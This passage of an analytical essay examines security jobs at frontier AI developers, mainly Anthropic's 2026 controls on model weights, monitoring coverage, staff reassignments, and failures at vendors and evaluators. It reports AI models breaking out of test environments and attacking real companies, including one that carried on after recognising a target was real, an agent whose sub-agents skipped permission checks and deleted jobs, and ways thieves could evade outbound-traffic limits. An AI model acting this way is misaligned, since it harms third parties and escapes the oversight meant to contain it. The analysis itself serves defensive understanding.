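| Network source rules | Using a stolen login from the attacker's own machines | Cloud security engineer |
| Network segmentation | Moving from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one | Network security engineer |
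| Cloud storage restrictions | Saving the weights somewhere outside the protected area | Cloud security engineer |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Copying the weights out quickly | Network and infrastructure engineers |
| Central monitoring | Doing any of this unnoticed | Detection engineer and incident responder |

A hypothetical attack shows how the controls work together. A criminal emails an Anthropic engineer a link to a fake login page, but the engineer's hardware key works only with the real site's address, so the page can't capture a usable login. Next the criminal gets a malicious program onto the engineer's laptop, but the laptop runs only approved software. A more skilled attacker might get past this step by hijacking an approved program, such as the web browser. The criminal then tries to steal a session token, the data a cloud service uses to recognize someone who has already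 logged in. For a powerful account, the token lasts an hour at most and the service rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so the criminal has to work quickly and through the company's own network.

To reach the weights, an engineer must also log in with a physical key, give a reason and get someone else's approval at the time of the request, and the permission soon expires. The approval requirement does little against two employees who conspire, or a colleague who approves every request without reading it. An identity engineer can build the approval system, but how well it works depends on the habits of everyone who uses it.

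Most of these jobs exist at any large company that relies on the cloud. Anthropic describes many of its controls as established good practice and singles out only its limits on outbound data as more unusual and experimental. A cloud security engineer from a bank could probably do much of this work without knowing how to train a language model. Some knowledge of AI helps in judging which exceptions to the controls are necessary, since researchers constantly want new tools and access. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next tasks, which suggests there were quite a few.

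The ten controls do little about tampered software and physical attacks. The 2025 document describes some separate measures against tampering. Programmers must cryptographically sign their changes to the most sensitive code, some changes need extra reviewers, and Claude helps to review routine ones. Application security engineers and the people who run the company's software build systems usually do this work. Physical security has become more pressing because Anthropic is building its own data centres and running more of its software directly on the hardware. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for "platform security" to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). These goals will need people who understand hardware, firmware and building security, who are less common in the software industry than cloud engineers.

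### What a limit on outbound traffic buys

When outbound traffic is limited, the time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the connection speed. Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so copying a whole model would take longer. These speeds are illustrations, not Anthropic's actual limits.

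| Data to copy | 1,000 megabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 terabytes | 8.9 hours | 3.7 days | 370 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

Copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, so a thief could start on a Friday evening and finish before anyone returned on Monday. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. The delay is useful only if someone is looking for the copying. If the security team has a 5 per cent chance of spotting it on any given day, the faster thief succeeds about 95 per cent of the time and the slower one less than 1 per cent of the time. If the daily chance of detection is only 0.1 per cent, the slower thief still succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. A network engineer who lowers the limit on transfer speed therefore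 makes the detection team's work more valuable, and vice versa.

A thief inside the network could shorten the theft by shrinking the weights first. Developers often do this to make a model cheaper to run, storing each number with fewer digits, usually with some loss of quality. Cutting a terabyte to a quarter of its size would reduce the time needed to copy it out from 93 days to 23. Using four exits at once would save the same amount of time if each had its own limit, so the limit on outgoing data has to apply to the total across all exits.

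The developer also has to move the weights itself. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and whenever it sends a new model to another data centre, it has to transfer several terabytes at a practical speed. Any route that allows this is an exception to the limit, and a thief who can imitate a legitimate transfer may be able to use it. An administrator who can raise the limit can also get around it, as can anyone who physically removes a storage drive holding the weights.

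In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and hoped to lower them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. It also reported that setting the limits improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why.

### Noticing an attack

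*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives unusually frank evidence about detection, although it mostly concerns Anthropic's own AI agents, not human thieves. According to the report, automated monitors check all of one category of internal AI activity, 25 per cent of another, and as little as 0.2 or 0.02 per cent of others. About 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking this monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

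In one incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. No one was monitoring the employee's AI use or the other agents that this agent started. Because of old instructions, the new agents also skipped their permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Staff found out because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

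In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) points to a larger lapse. During testing, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records.

None of this shows how closely Anthropic watches the machines that hold its weights, which it may monitor much more closely than a test environment. But both discoveries depended on an accident or on trouble elsewhere, and a quiet theft of weights might involve neither. By January 2027, Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of intruders, dishonest staff or misbehaving models. This will require detection engineers to build the system and, probably for some time, people who can tell real alarms from false ones.

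### The attackers Anthropic does not plan to stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 security covers attacks by criminals, activists, corporate spies and state hackers whose campaigns target many organisations. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by chaining together several zero-days, or about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders".

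Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes an unskilled engineer with the right permissions but not a skilled hacker in the marketing department, who counts as a basic insider. Two-person approval still hinders sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would stop a determined one from stealing the weights.

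Anthropic's reason for excluding state attackers has also changed. In May 2025, it judged that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm, and its policy was that further tests should confirm this. By February 2026, it said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Meanwhile, the models had become much more useful to steal. The August edition disclosed an unreleased model somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had deployed externally, and Mowshowitz objects that the company still protects it only to the ASL-3 standard.

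In August Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day chains. It expects protecting weights to get harder for several reasons. Computing capacity is growing across suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI is improving faster than defences, so attackers are becoming more capable. Developers are also checking customers more carefully and making distillation harder, which increases the incentive to steal by making theft a relatively easier way to get a model without safeguards.

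Blocking distillation may push some attackers towards stealing the weights instead, which complicates the case for security work in general. Defences against distillation and weight theft therefore need to improve together. The additional theft attempts would come mainly from attackers able to steal weights, who are mostly the states that ASL-3 security is not designed to stop.

The August list has caveats on six of its ten controls, but Anthropic removed the caveats from the public version and did not say which six controls they apply to. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers. However, outsiders therefore know what the controls are but not how completely they work.

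### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, which is enough to stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta puts both companies below SL3. These articles all retell the Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its internal systems.

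The reply is a fair caution, since a reviewer who cannot inspect the systems has to rely on interviews and documents. A single rating for a whole company also leaves out differences between kinds of attack. A developer might have SL4 protection against theft over the network but only SL2 protection against physical tampering with its hardware.

Still, Anthropic's own documents support much the same rating. SL3 requires protection against both criminal syndicates and insiders with real access. Anthropic claims protection against the syndicates but not against insiders with access to the weights, so if its claims are accurate, it is at or a little below SL3. OpenAI has made no comparable public statement, so the report's rating of OpenAI depends more heavily on the two unnamed people.

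The shortfall looks larger when measured against Anthropic's own recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) sets out what the company thinks all developers should do as models become more dangerous. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has about doubled, which suggests that this point is near, although METR used a more recent baseline.

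### What developers have promised

Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry but does not commit the company to reaching it alone. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The policy also includes some commitments that apply only if Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

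Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard and to pursuing public goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has said that falling short of them would "reflect poorly" on the company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Other developers' promises are hard to compare because each describes a different thing:

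- Google DeepMind ties its recommendations to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. It presents these as minimum levels for the whole field.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two tiers of dangerous capability. A model in the "High" tier needs strong security controls. If a model approached the "Critical" tier, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified controls good enough for it.
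- xAI, in its risk management framework of August 2025, aims to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That target is close to the one for ASL-3.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 would limit access to a "Critical" model to a small number of experts and protect it as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

All four texts date from 2025, and such documents change quickly. Anthropic had issued five versions of its policy by February 2026.

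None of these plainly promises to stop a leading state from stealing today's models. Meta's wording explicitly allows commercial cost to limit protection. OpenAI's is firmer because it would halt work, but its force depends on when OpenAI decides that a model is close to the tier. Google DeepMind's levels are the easiest for an outsider to check because RAND has published the measures for each.

The wording of a company's security commitments affects what its security employees can achieve. An engineer who wants researchers to accept an inconvenient control can point to a written commitment, and persuading them is much easier if it names a standard the company has not yet met. If it promises only suitable protection, the engineer first has to convince them of what is suitable.

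### Who could close the gap

Anthropic's plans suggest that better security requires getting many small things right. Its main security goal, due by July 2027, is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements to its internal systems. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". It looks like more engineers would help with this work.

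Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an experiment with networks cut off from the internet, which RAND's highest security level relies on. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase, an inventory of components with estimates of cost and time, by 15 May 2026. In early May it postponed the deadline to 30 September to free resources for a list of more ordinary security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

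By October Anthropic was somewhat more hopeful. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but had done little on the physical security they would also need. It now plans to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future", and has begun using other controls from the inventory. Running a finished model is probably easier to isolate than training one, since text goes in and text comes out, while researchers who train models constantly need new code, data and tools.

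In a second experiment, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether its service's answers come from a particular set of weights, so that an intruder could not secretly swap in an altered model. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal traffic of this kind, which caught one harmless and extremely rare fault. The check prevents one form of sabotage after training, but it does not detect whether someone corrupted the weights during training.

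When Anthropic chose two projects in April, it left out several other ideas from its February 2026 list, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, letting researchers use models only through an interface that hides the weights, and extra protection for its most valuable research insights. Some of this work may be going on under other names, but the list and the delay in May both suggest that Anthropic had more worthwhile security projects than people to do them. This is the best evidence here that an additional employee would be useful.

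It is hard to say how useful one engineer's security work is, because attackers choose their route and the value of closing one depends on whether colleagues close the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has ten independent routes to the weights, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, and tries them all. The chance that at least one works is about 89 per cent. An engineer who completely closes one route lowers this to about 87 per cent, a small reduction for what may be years of work. If colleagues have already closed eight of the ten, closing the ninth lowers the chance from 36 to 20 per cent.

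Some controls affect many routes at once. Every theft over a network has to send the data out, however the thief got in. If better outbound limits and monitoring halved the chance of success on each of the ten routes, the overall chance of theft would fall from 89 to about 65 per cent. By this reasoning, a specialist who works on such a shared control can do far more than one who fixes a single weakness, at least until attackers find a way around it. There are fewer of these jobs, and a developer is likely to give them to its most experienced staff.

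Other obstacles are beyond most employees' control. A new engineer at Anthropic cannot fix the defences of a cloud provider that holds a copy of the weights, or supply equipment that nobody yet makes. A private company also cannot easily find out which of its staff a foreign intelligence service has approached. Government help would matter here, and Mehta reports that experts are calling for more investment and more government oversight.

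Security measures can also slow research. Anthropic admits that work on its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". If managers will not accept slower research, another engineer will change little by building controls, because nobody will turn them on. An engineer might change the managers' decision by showing, for example, that isolation slows researchers by 5 per cent rather than the 50 per cent the managers had feared.

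In its advice to the industry, the February policy also recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". This recommendation does not commit Anthropic to adopting them. A security employee could design such controls but may need approval from someone the controls would restrict.

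## What happened when Anthropic moved staff to security in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic slowed other work to strengthen its security. In early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved to security and safeguards from pretraining, in which a model first learns from vast amounts of data, or from reinforcement learning, which trains it further by rewarding good results. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

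The main source for these events is Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The events are the best public evidence of what a large amount of extra security labour achieves inside a frontier developer. If all 150 engineers worked full time for three months, they put in about 37 person-years. Chaver's whole research community, equivalent to 40 to 60 full-time workers, would need eight to eleven months to do as much. The 37 person-years include some engineers' work on reliability or privacy rather than security, but exclude the researchers' work.

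### Why Anthropic did it

Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, for three reasons:

- Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want it.
- Its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that traditional ways of granting access and monitoring could not handle.
- It was adding infrastructure so quickly that a security effort of fixed size could not keep up.

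Agents make monitoring harder because their normal behaviour would look suspicious in a person. A conventional system might raise an alarm when an engineer logs in at four in the morning or opens a thousand files in a minute, but an agent may do both every day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

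As a company's infrastructure grows, a team that inspects each new system by hand needs more people. A safe default setting applies to every new system automatically, so most of the work happens once, when people design it and fix whatever it breaks. A short burst of labour is therefore more useful than it might seem.

In late March, shortly before the effort began, Fortune (2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog had been publicly accessible, including an apparent draft announcement of a new model. Anthropic does not mention this lapse, and there is no evidence that it prompted the reassignment. But Anthropic published its reasons almost five months after the decision, and explanations written afterward often simplify how a decision was made.

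### What the engineers changed

Anthropic lists six results. Most of them strengthen the kinds of control it already had, such as limits on access and outbound traffic.

**Fewer accounts with standing access.** An account with standing access can always reach a system, without a fresh request. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with this kind of access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The number matters because an intruder needs only one such account. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. With 200 accounts, the chance that an intruder gets at least one is about 87 per cent, and with 20 it is about 18 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

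Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing connections unless someone has made an exception. A limit on transfer speed only slows a thief down, whereas a block forces the thief to find an existing exception or create one. According to Fortune (2026), the change cut off "most" outbound internet traffic, which suggests that some exceptions remain. The value of the block depends on how many exceptions there are and who can add more.

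Anthropic now requires its internal services to prove their identity before they communicate. In many corporate networks, one program accepts another's requests simply because both are inside the network, so an intruder who takes over a minor machine can send requests to important ones. Anthropic's requirement does not help if the intruder has taken over a service that has a legitimate reason to make the request.

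Anthropic removed outdated configurations and internal services that several teams shared. Old systems tend to lack newer protections, and a shared service can let an intruder move from one team's work to another's.

Anthropic strengthened the isolation of the environments in which its programs run, making it harder for a malicious program or a misbehaving model to escape.

Security staff now have better records from each computer, so they can see more of what happens on it in real time. Someone still has to notice a strange entry and act on it.

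Some of these improvements will last longer than others without further work. A retired server stays retired, but permissions tend to build up again as people change projects and ask for exceptions. Somebody has to keep removing them after the product engineers return to their usual work.

The effort also had a large gap. Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, where the incidents the company disclosed in July took place. Even a very large workforce directed by specialists can overlook a weakness that nobody put on the list, which is an argument for having at least a few people whose job is to look for what the others have left out.

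### How much outsiders can verify

Anthropic gives no figures for any of the six results. A reduction in accounts with standing access, for example, could mean a cut from 500 to 400 or from 500 to five. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and Fortune's September article do not help much, because both take their account of the reassignment from the company.

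Rep. Casar's office has also had difficulty getting details from Anthropic. Its follow-up letter listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A good answer would reveal a lot about the spring's work, since reducing that reach was one of its purposes. It would also help an attacker, so Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep it from the public, but less reason to keep it from a legislator who can receive it in confidence.

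Even complete figures would not show how much the reassignment achieved. Anthropic had planned since 2025 to tighten its limits on outbound data, and its security team might have made some of the same changes a few months later without the reassigned staff. A company also cannot report intrusions it failed to notice, so any drop in reported theft attempts after April could mean that attackers gave up or that they got better at hiding.

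The only outside check on the result is indirect. Security reviews reported in December still put Anthropic at or just below SL3. The engineering therefore seems to have made the existing kind of protection more thorough without raising the company to the next level. This is roughly what one would expect from RAND's scale, because SL4 relies on hardware-enforced limits that product engineers cannot build in one spring.

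*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including METR and the consultancy Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. This may lead to better checks, but access to models does not necessarily include access to network settings, and an evaluator who studies how a model behaves may never see the list of accounts that can copy it.

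### The security goals during the same year

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, helps show what the extra staff could and could not do. Anthropic says that many of the goals require people from different departments to work together, and that it publishes them to force this coordination. The table lists the security goals alongside the staff moves.

| 2026 | Staff | Security goals |
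|---|---|---|
| April | About 150 product engineers begin moving | Anthropic selects two research projects, on isolated networks and on checking which weights produced an answer |
| May | The reassignment is under way | Anthropic delays the first phase of the isolated-network project by four and a half months |
| Early summer to September | Most teams meet their criteria | Anthropic completes prototypes for both projects |
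| October | No new reassignment announced | Anthropic adds goals for data centres and platform security |
| November | Anthropic announces that dozens more staff have moved and over 100 will follow | The main hardening goal is still due by 1 July 2027 |

The delay in May is the most informative entry because it suggests that Anthropic was short of a particular kind of specialist. The company had just given security a large temporary workforce, yet it still had to choose between the isolated-network project and ordinary improvements. If product engineers could have done the work, it would have had less need to choose. The project may instead have been delayed because it looked less promising, since Anthropic had come to doubt that such networks were feasible soon.

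Anthropic originally planned for the isolated-network project to simulate physical security as well as networks and restricted remote connections. It set the physical controls aside "in favor of other work", but in October judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. That judgment is defensible, since the first phase required only an inventory and some estimates. However, Anthropic was assessing its own work, and a reader who saw only the word "completed" would not learn that the physical part was missing.

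These non-binding goals have changed often, and Mowshowitz guesses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic keeps them out of its main policy for that reason. Anthropic has said it will try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it cannot carry it out, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has changed its priorities or lacks the staff to pursue both the old ones and the new.

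The July 2027 target deserves more attention than the delays, because the models most worth stealing may arrive several months before Anthropic finishes protecting them. Anthropic thinks its models could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its examples do not include the main list of security improvements. In October it added the two new areas to the July 2027 goal without moving the date. The goal also does not require the whole list, so Anthropic could meet it with the hardest items undone.

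### Whether one more hire would have mattered

A sceptic could take the reassignment as a reason not to apply for a security job at Anthropic. If an applicant turns the job down, the company can move someone from another team, so the counterfactual share in the formula is small. Anthropic also isn't short of money, since its stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

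But a company with enough security staff would not have had to stop developing most new features. Reassigning people to security takes them off other work, which gives managers a reason to start late and stop early. Permanent staff can keep working between emergencies, when nobody else is looking for old permissions to remove.

Later events support this second reading. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that dozens of technical employees had already moved indefinitely from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and security work. More than 100 others were now moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly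 to improve the security of its weights. Most of the teams reassigned in April had met their criteria by early summer, but within months the company needed to reassign people again, this time with no stated return date.

The delay also affects whether managers will accept inconvenient controls. Amodei said that it was not a response to any specific incident and that he would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January. The possibility of an extension gives security engineers at Anthropic more bargaining power than most, at least for now. However, smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Six weeks is long enough to finish and enforce existing controls, but far too short to develop the missing equipment needed for SL5.

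How much a new employee adds depends on whether they direct the work or do more of what existing staff already do. Product engineers are useful in a hardening effort because they know their own systems. The engineer who built a service probably knows which outside connections it needs, while a newcomer would have to ask. Someone still has to direct the work by deciding which connections are too dangerous to allow, what each team must fix first and when it has done enough.

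Suppose, with invented numbers, that one specialist directs 15 product engineers and makes each of them 20 per cent more useful. The specialist adds the equivalent of three engineers, on top of their own work. If the company already has enough people to direct the effort, a newcomer who joins in adds less than 1 per cent to the labour of 150. This difference matters most for competent generalists, because Anthropic can replace them from within. Its October goals also require experts on firmware and the physical protection of data centres, and it is harder to see how the company could turn product engineers into those.

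### What automation does to these jobs

Anthropic can also add security labour by giving the work to AI, without moving or hiring anyone. In October it reported that, in all 24 comparisons, its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human entry from its bug bounties, which pay people to find flaws. The system was testing the filters that block misuse, not the networks that protect the weights.

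Testing filters is unusually easy to automate. A tester can try thousands of requests with little effort, sees at once whether the filter blocked each one, and does no damage when an attempt fails. An attack on a working network may take many steps, and a careless attempt can shut down systems that people need. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI can replace a network security team, though it suggests that careers in finding holes in filters are at risk.

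Network security is changing too, though less dramatically. Anthropic already uses its models to look for weaknesses in the closed environments where it trains and tests other models, and software automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have a system that can investigate, with little or no human involvement, certain cyberattacks carried out using its products.

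Automation of this kind may help each security engineer achieve more while reducing the number of engineers a company needs for some tasks. For example, an engineer might spend 40 per cent of the week finding flaws and 60 per cent fixing them and getting colleagues to accept the fixes. If AI took over all the finding, that engineer could fix about two-thirds more flaws in the same week, but someone whose whole job was finding flaws would have less to do.

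People also become a bottleneck when machines produce more warnings than they can read. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. During spring 2026, automated checks flagged over 10 per cent of the practice tasks Anthropic was using in reinforcement learning, for problems such as being broken or letting the model cheat. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. These reviewers were doing quality control, but a tired security analyst could dismiss a warning about stolen weights in the same way.

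Software can stop a model's activity automatically, but developers still rely on people to work out what happened and whether it is safe to continue. Anthropic's newest monitor for model tests blocks a suspected escape, ends the task and alerts a human. Fortune reports that OpenAI has tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the problem in that time.

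Beginners are most at risk from this change. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and the ability to carry out a task. Their findings cover the whole company, so security may differ. But sorting alarms and checking settings are common first jobs in security, and they are among the easier ones to hand to an agent. If developers stop hiring people for these jobs, it is unclear where the experienced specialists of a few years from now will learn their trade.

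## Failures at suppliers and testers, and copying through customer accounts

Anthropic's hardening effort in spring 2026 focused on its own systems, but many people outside a developer can also reach its models. Contractors talk to them to produce training data, outside testers run them with some safeguards off, and customers pay for their answers. Each kind of access led to a serious failure in 2026. Some of the jobs that might have prevented these failures are at the developer, the nearest of the five distances, while others are at companies that few people would consider part of frontier AI.

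### Contractors at data-labelling vendors

Developers pay data-labelling vendors to supply people who chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had such access to Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on the company's August Risk Report. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted these people.

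After a tip from outside the company in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for models outside their assigned tasks, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public and which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not get any model weights or customer data.

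The 90-minute response time counts only from when Anthropic learned of the access. By then, the contractors had been able to use the model for about two weeks. Halving the response time would have shortened their access by 45 minutes, whereas a monitor that noticed the odd requests within a day would have shortened it by almost two weeks. thezvi thinks the most worrying use of such access would have been distillation, for which two weeks could be long enough.

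Also in April, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group was regularly using Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. One member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group also reportedly used data from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people for AI training. If the report is right, the secrecy of a frontier model depended partly on how well a recruitment company protected its data. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor. This may or may not be the incident in the Risk Report.

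The other failure at the vendors lasted much longer. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any of the vendors' traffic, which came to about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 per person. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught, so nobody could have discovered the gap from those records.

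Anthropic later had one of its models check every message people sent during those eleven months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the testers' conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is fairly good evidence for this, although staff would not have seen any misuse that the model failed to mark. The vendors' screening is less reassuring, since Anthropic concedes that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

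Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February Risk Report. The company now rates the risk in February as "low" rather than "very low", and says the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

Only someone at Anthropic could easily have prevented the missing filters, because the vendors presumably could not see the setting. An engineer there could have written a program that tests every route to the models each morning with a harmless message the filters should block. The gap would then have lasted a day. Two people with different employers could have prevented the harm from the stolen key. A security engineer responsible for the data-collection platform might have found the flaw before the contractors did. An identity engineer at Anthropic could have made each key work only for the models its user needed, so that stealing one was hardly worth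 the trouble. Restricting the keys also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### AI models that attacked real companies during tests

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in first. It said an autonomous AI agent was responsible but that it did not know which model the agent ran on. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI did not announce until 21 July that its own models were responsible.

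OpenAI had learned this almost by chance. Willison, a software developer who reconstructed the events from a video about the incident, writes that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI's models had used. Hugging Face's security staff had already cancelled the credentials because the attacker had used them.

The breach exposed internal datasets and users' credentials at Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and says that the incident did not affect its customer data. The models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, and they escaped the test environment through a zero-day vulnerability. Testers often remove safeguards to learn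 what a model can do without them, but containment then depends entirely on the isolation of the test environment.

An engineer who builds such walls cannot rule out unknown flaws in other companies' software. Someone watching the test could have helped more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports early signals, and Willison's timeline begins on 7 May, more than two months before the disclosure. The person most likely to have prevented this incident would therefore have been a detection engineer inside OpenAI with the authority to stop an experiment over an ambiguous warning.

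Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's subsequent review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations while working in or with a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluator. The 141,006 figure is the number of runs checked, although thezvi gives it as the number of times the models had unintended access.

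All six runs were exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did have it, and when they came across real companies they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on even after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.
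- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry's own security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

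The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but Anthropic found all three only on 24 July, the day after its review began. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an automated monitor checked only 0.2 per cent of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred. At that rate, a monitor may pick up part of a long attack, but is unlikely to pick up enough to distinguish a real target from a fictional one.

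In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better network settings would have prevented these attacks but would not have changed what the models were inclined to do with an open connection.

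A third case shows that even a government tester can lose control of a model. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which it deliberately gave internet access. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute disclosed the problem itself on 4 August. The danger was already public when the runs began, four days after OpenAI's announcement.

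### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after these incidents. It has since resumed them, and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The table lists the main practices and the kind of specialist who could carry them out.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Specialist |
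|---|---|---|
| Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation | Both companies wrongly believed that the test machines were offline | Network or infrastructure engineer |
| Have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close human supervision | A model may find a flaw that nobody knew about | Red-teamer |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Models looked for other targets when they could not reach the fictional one | Evaluation designer |
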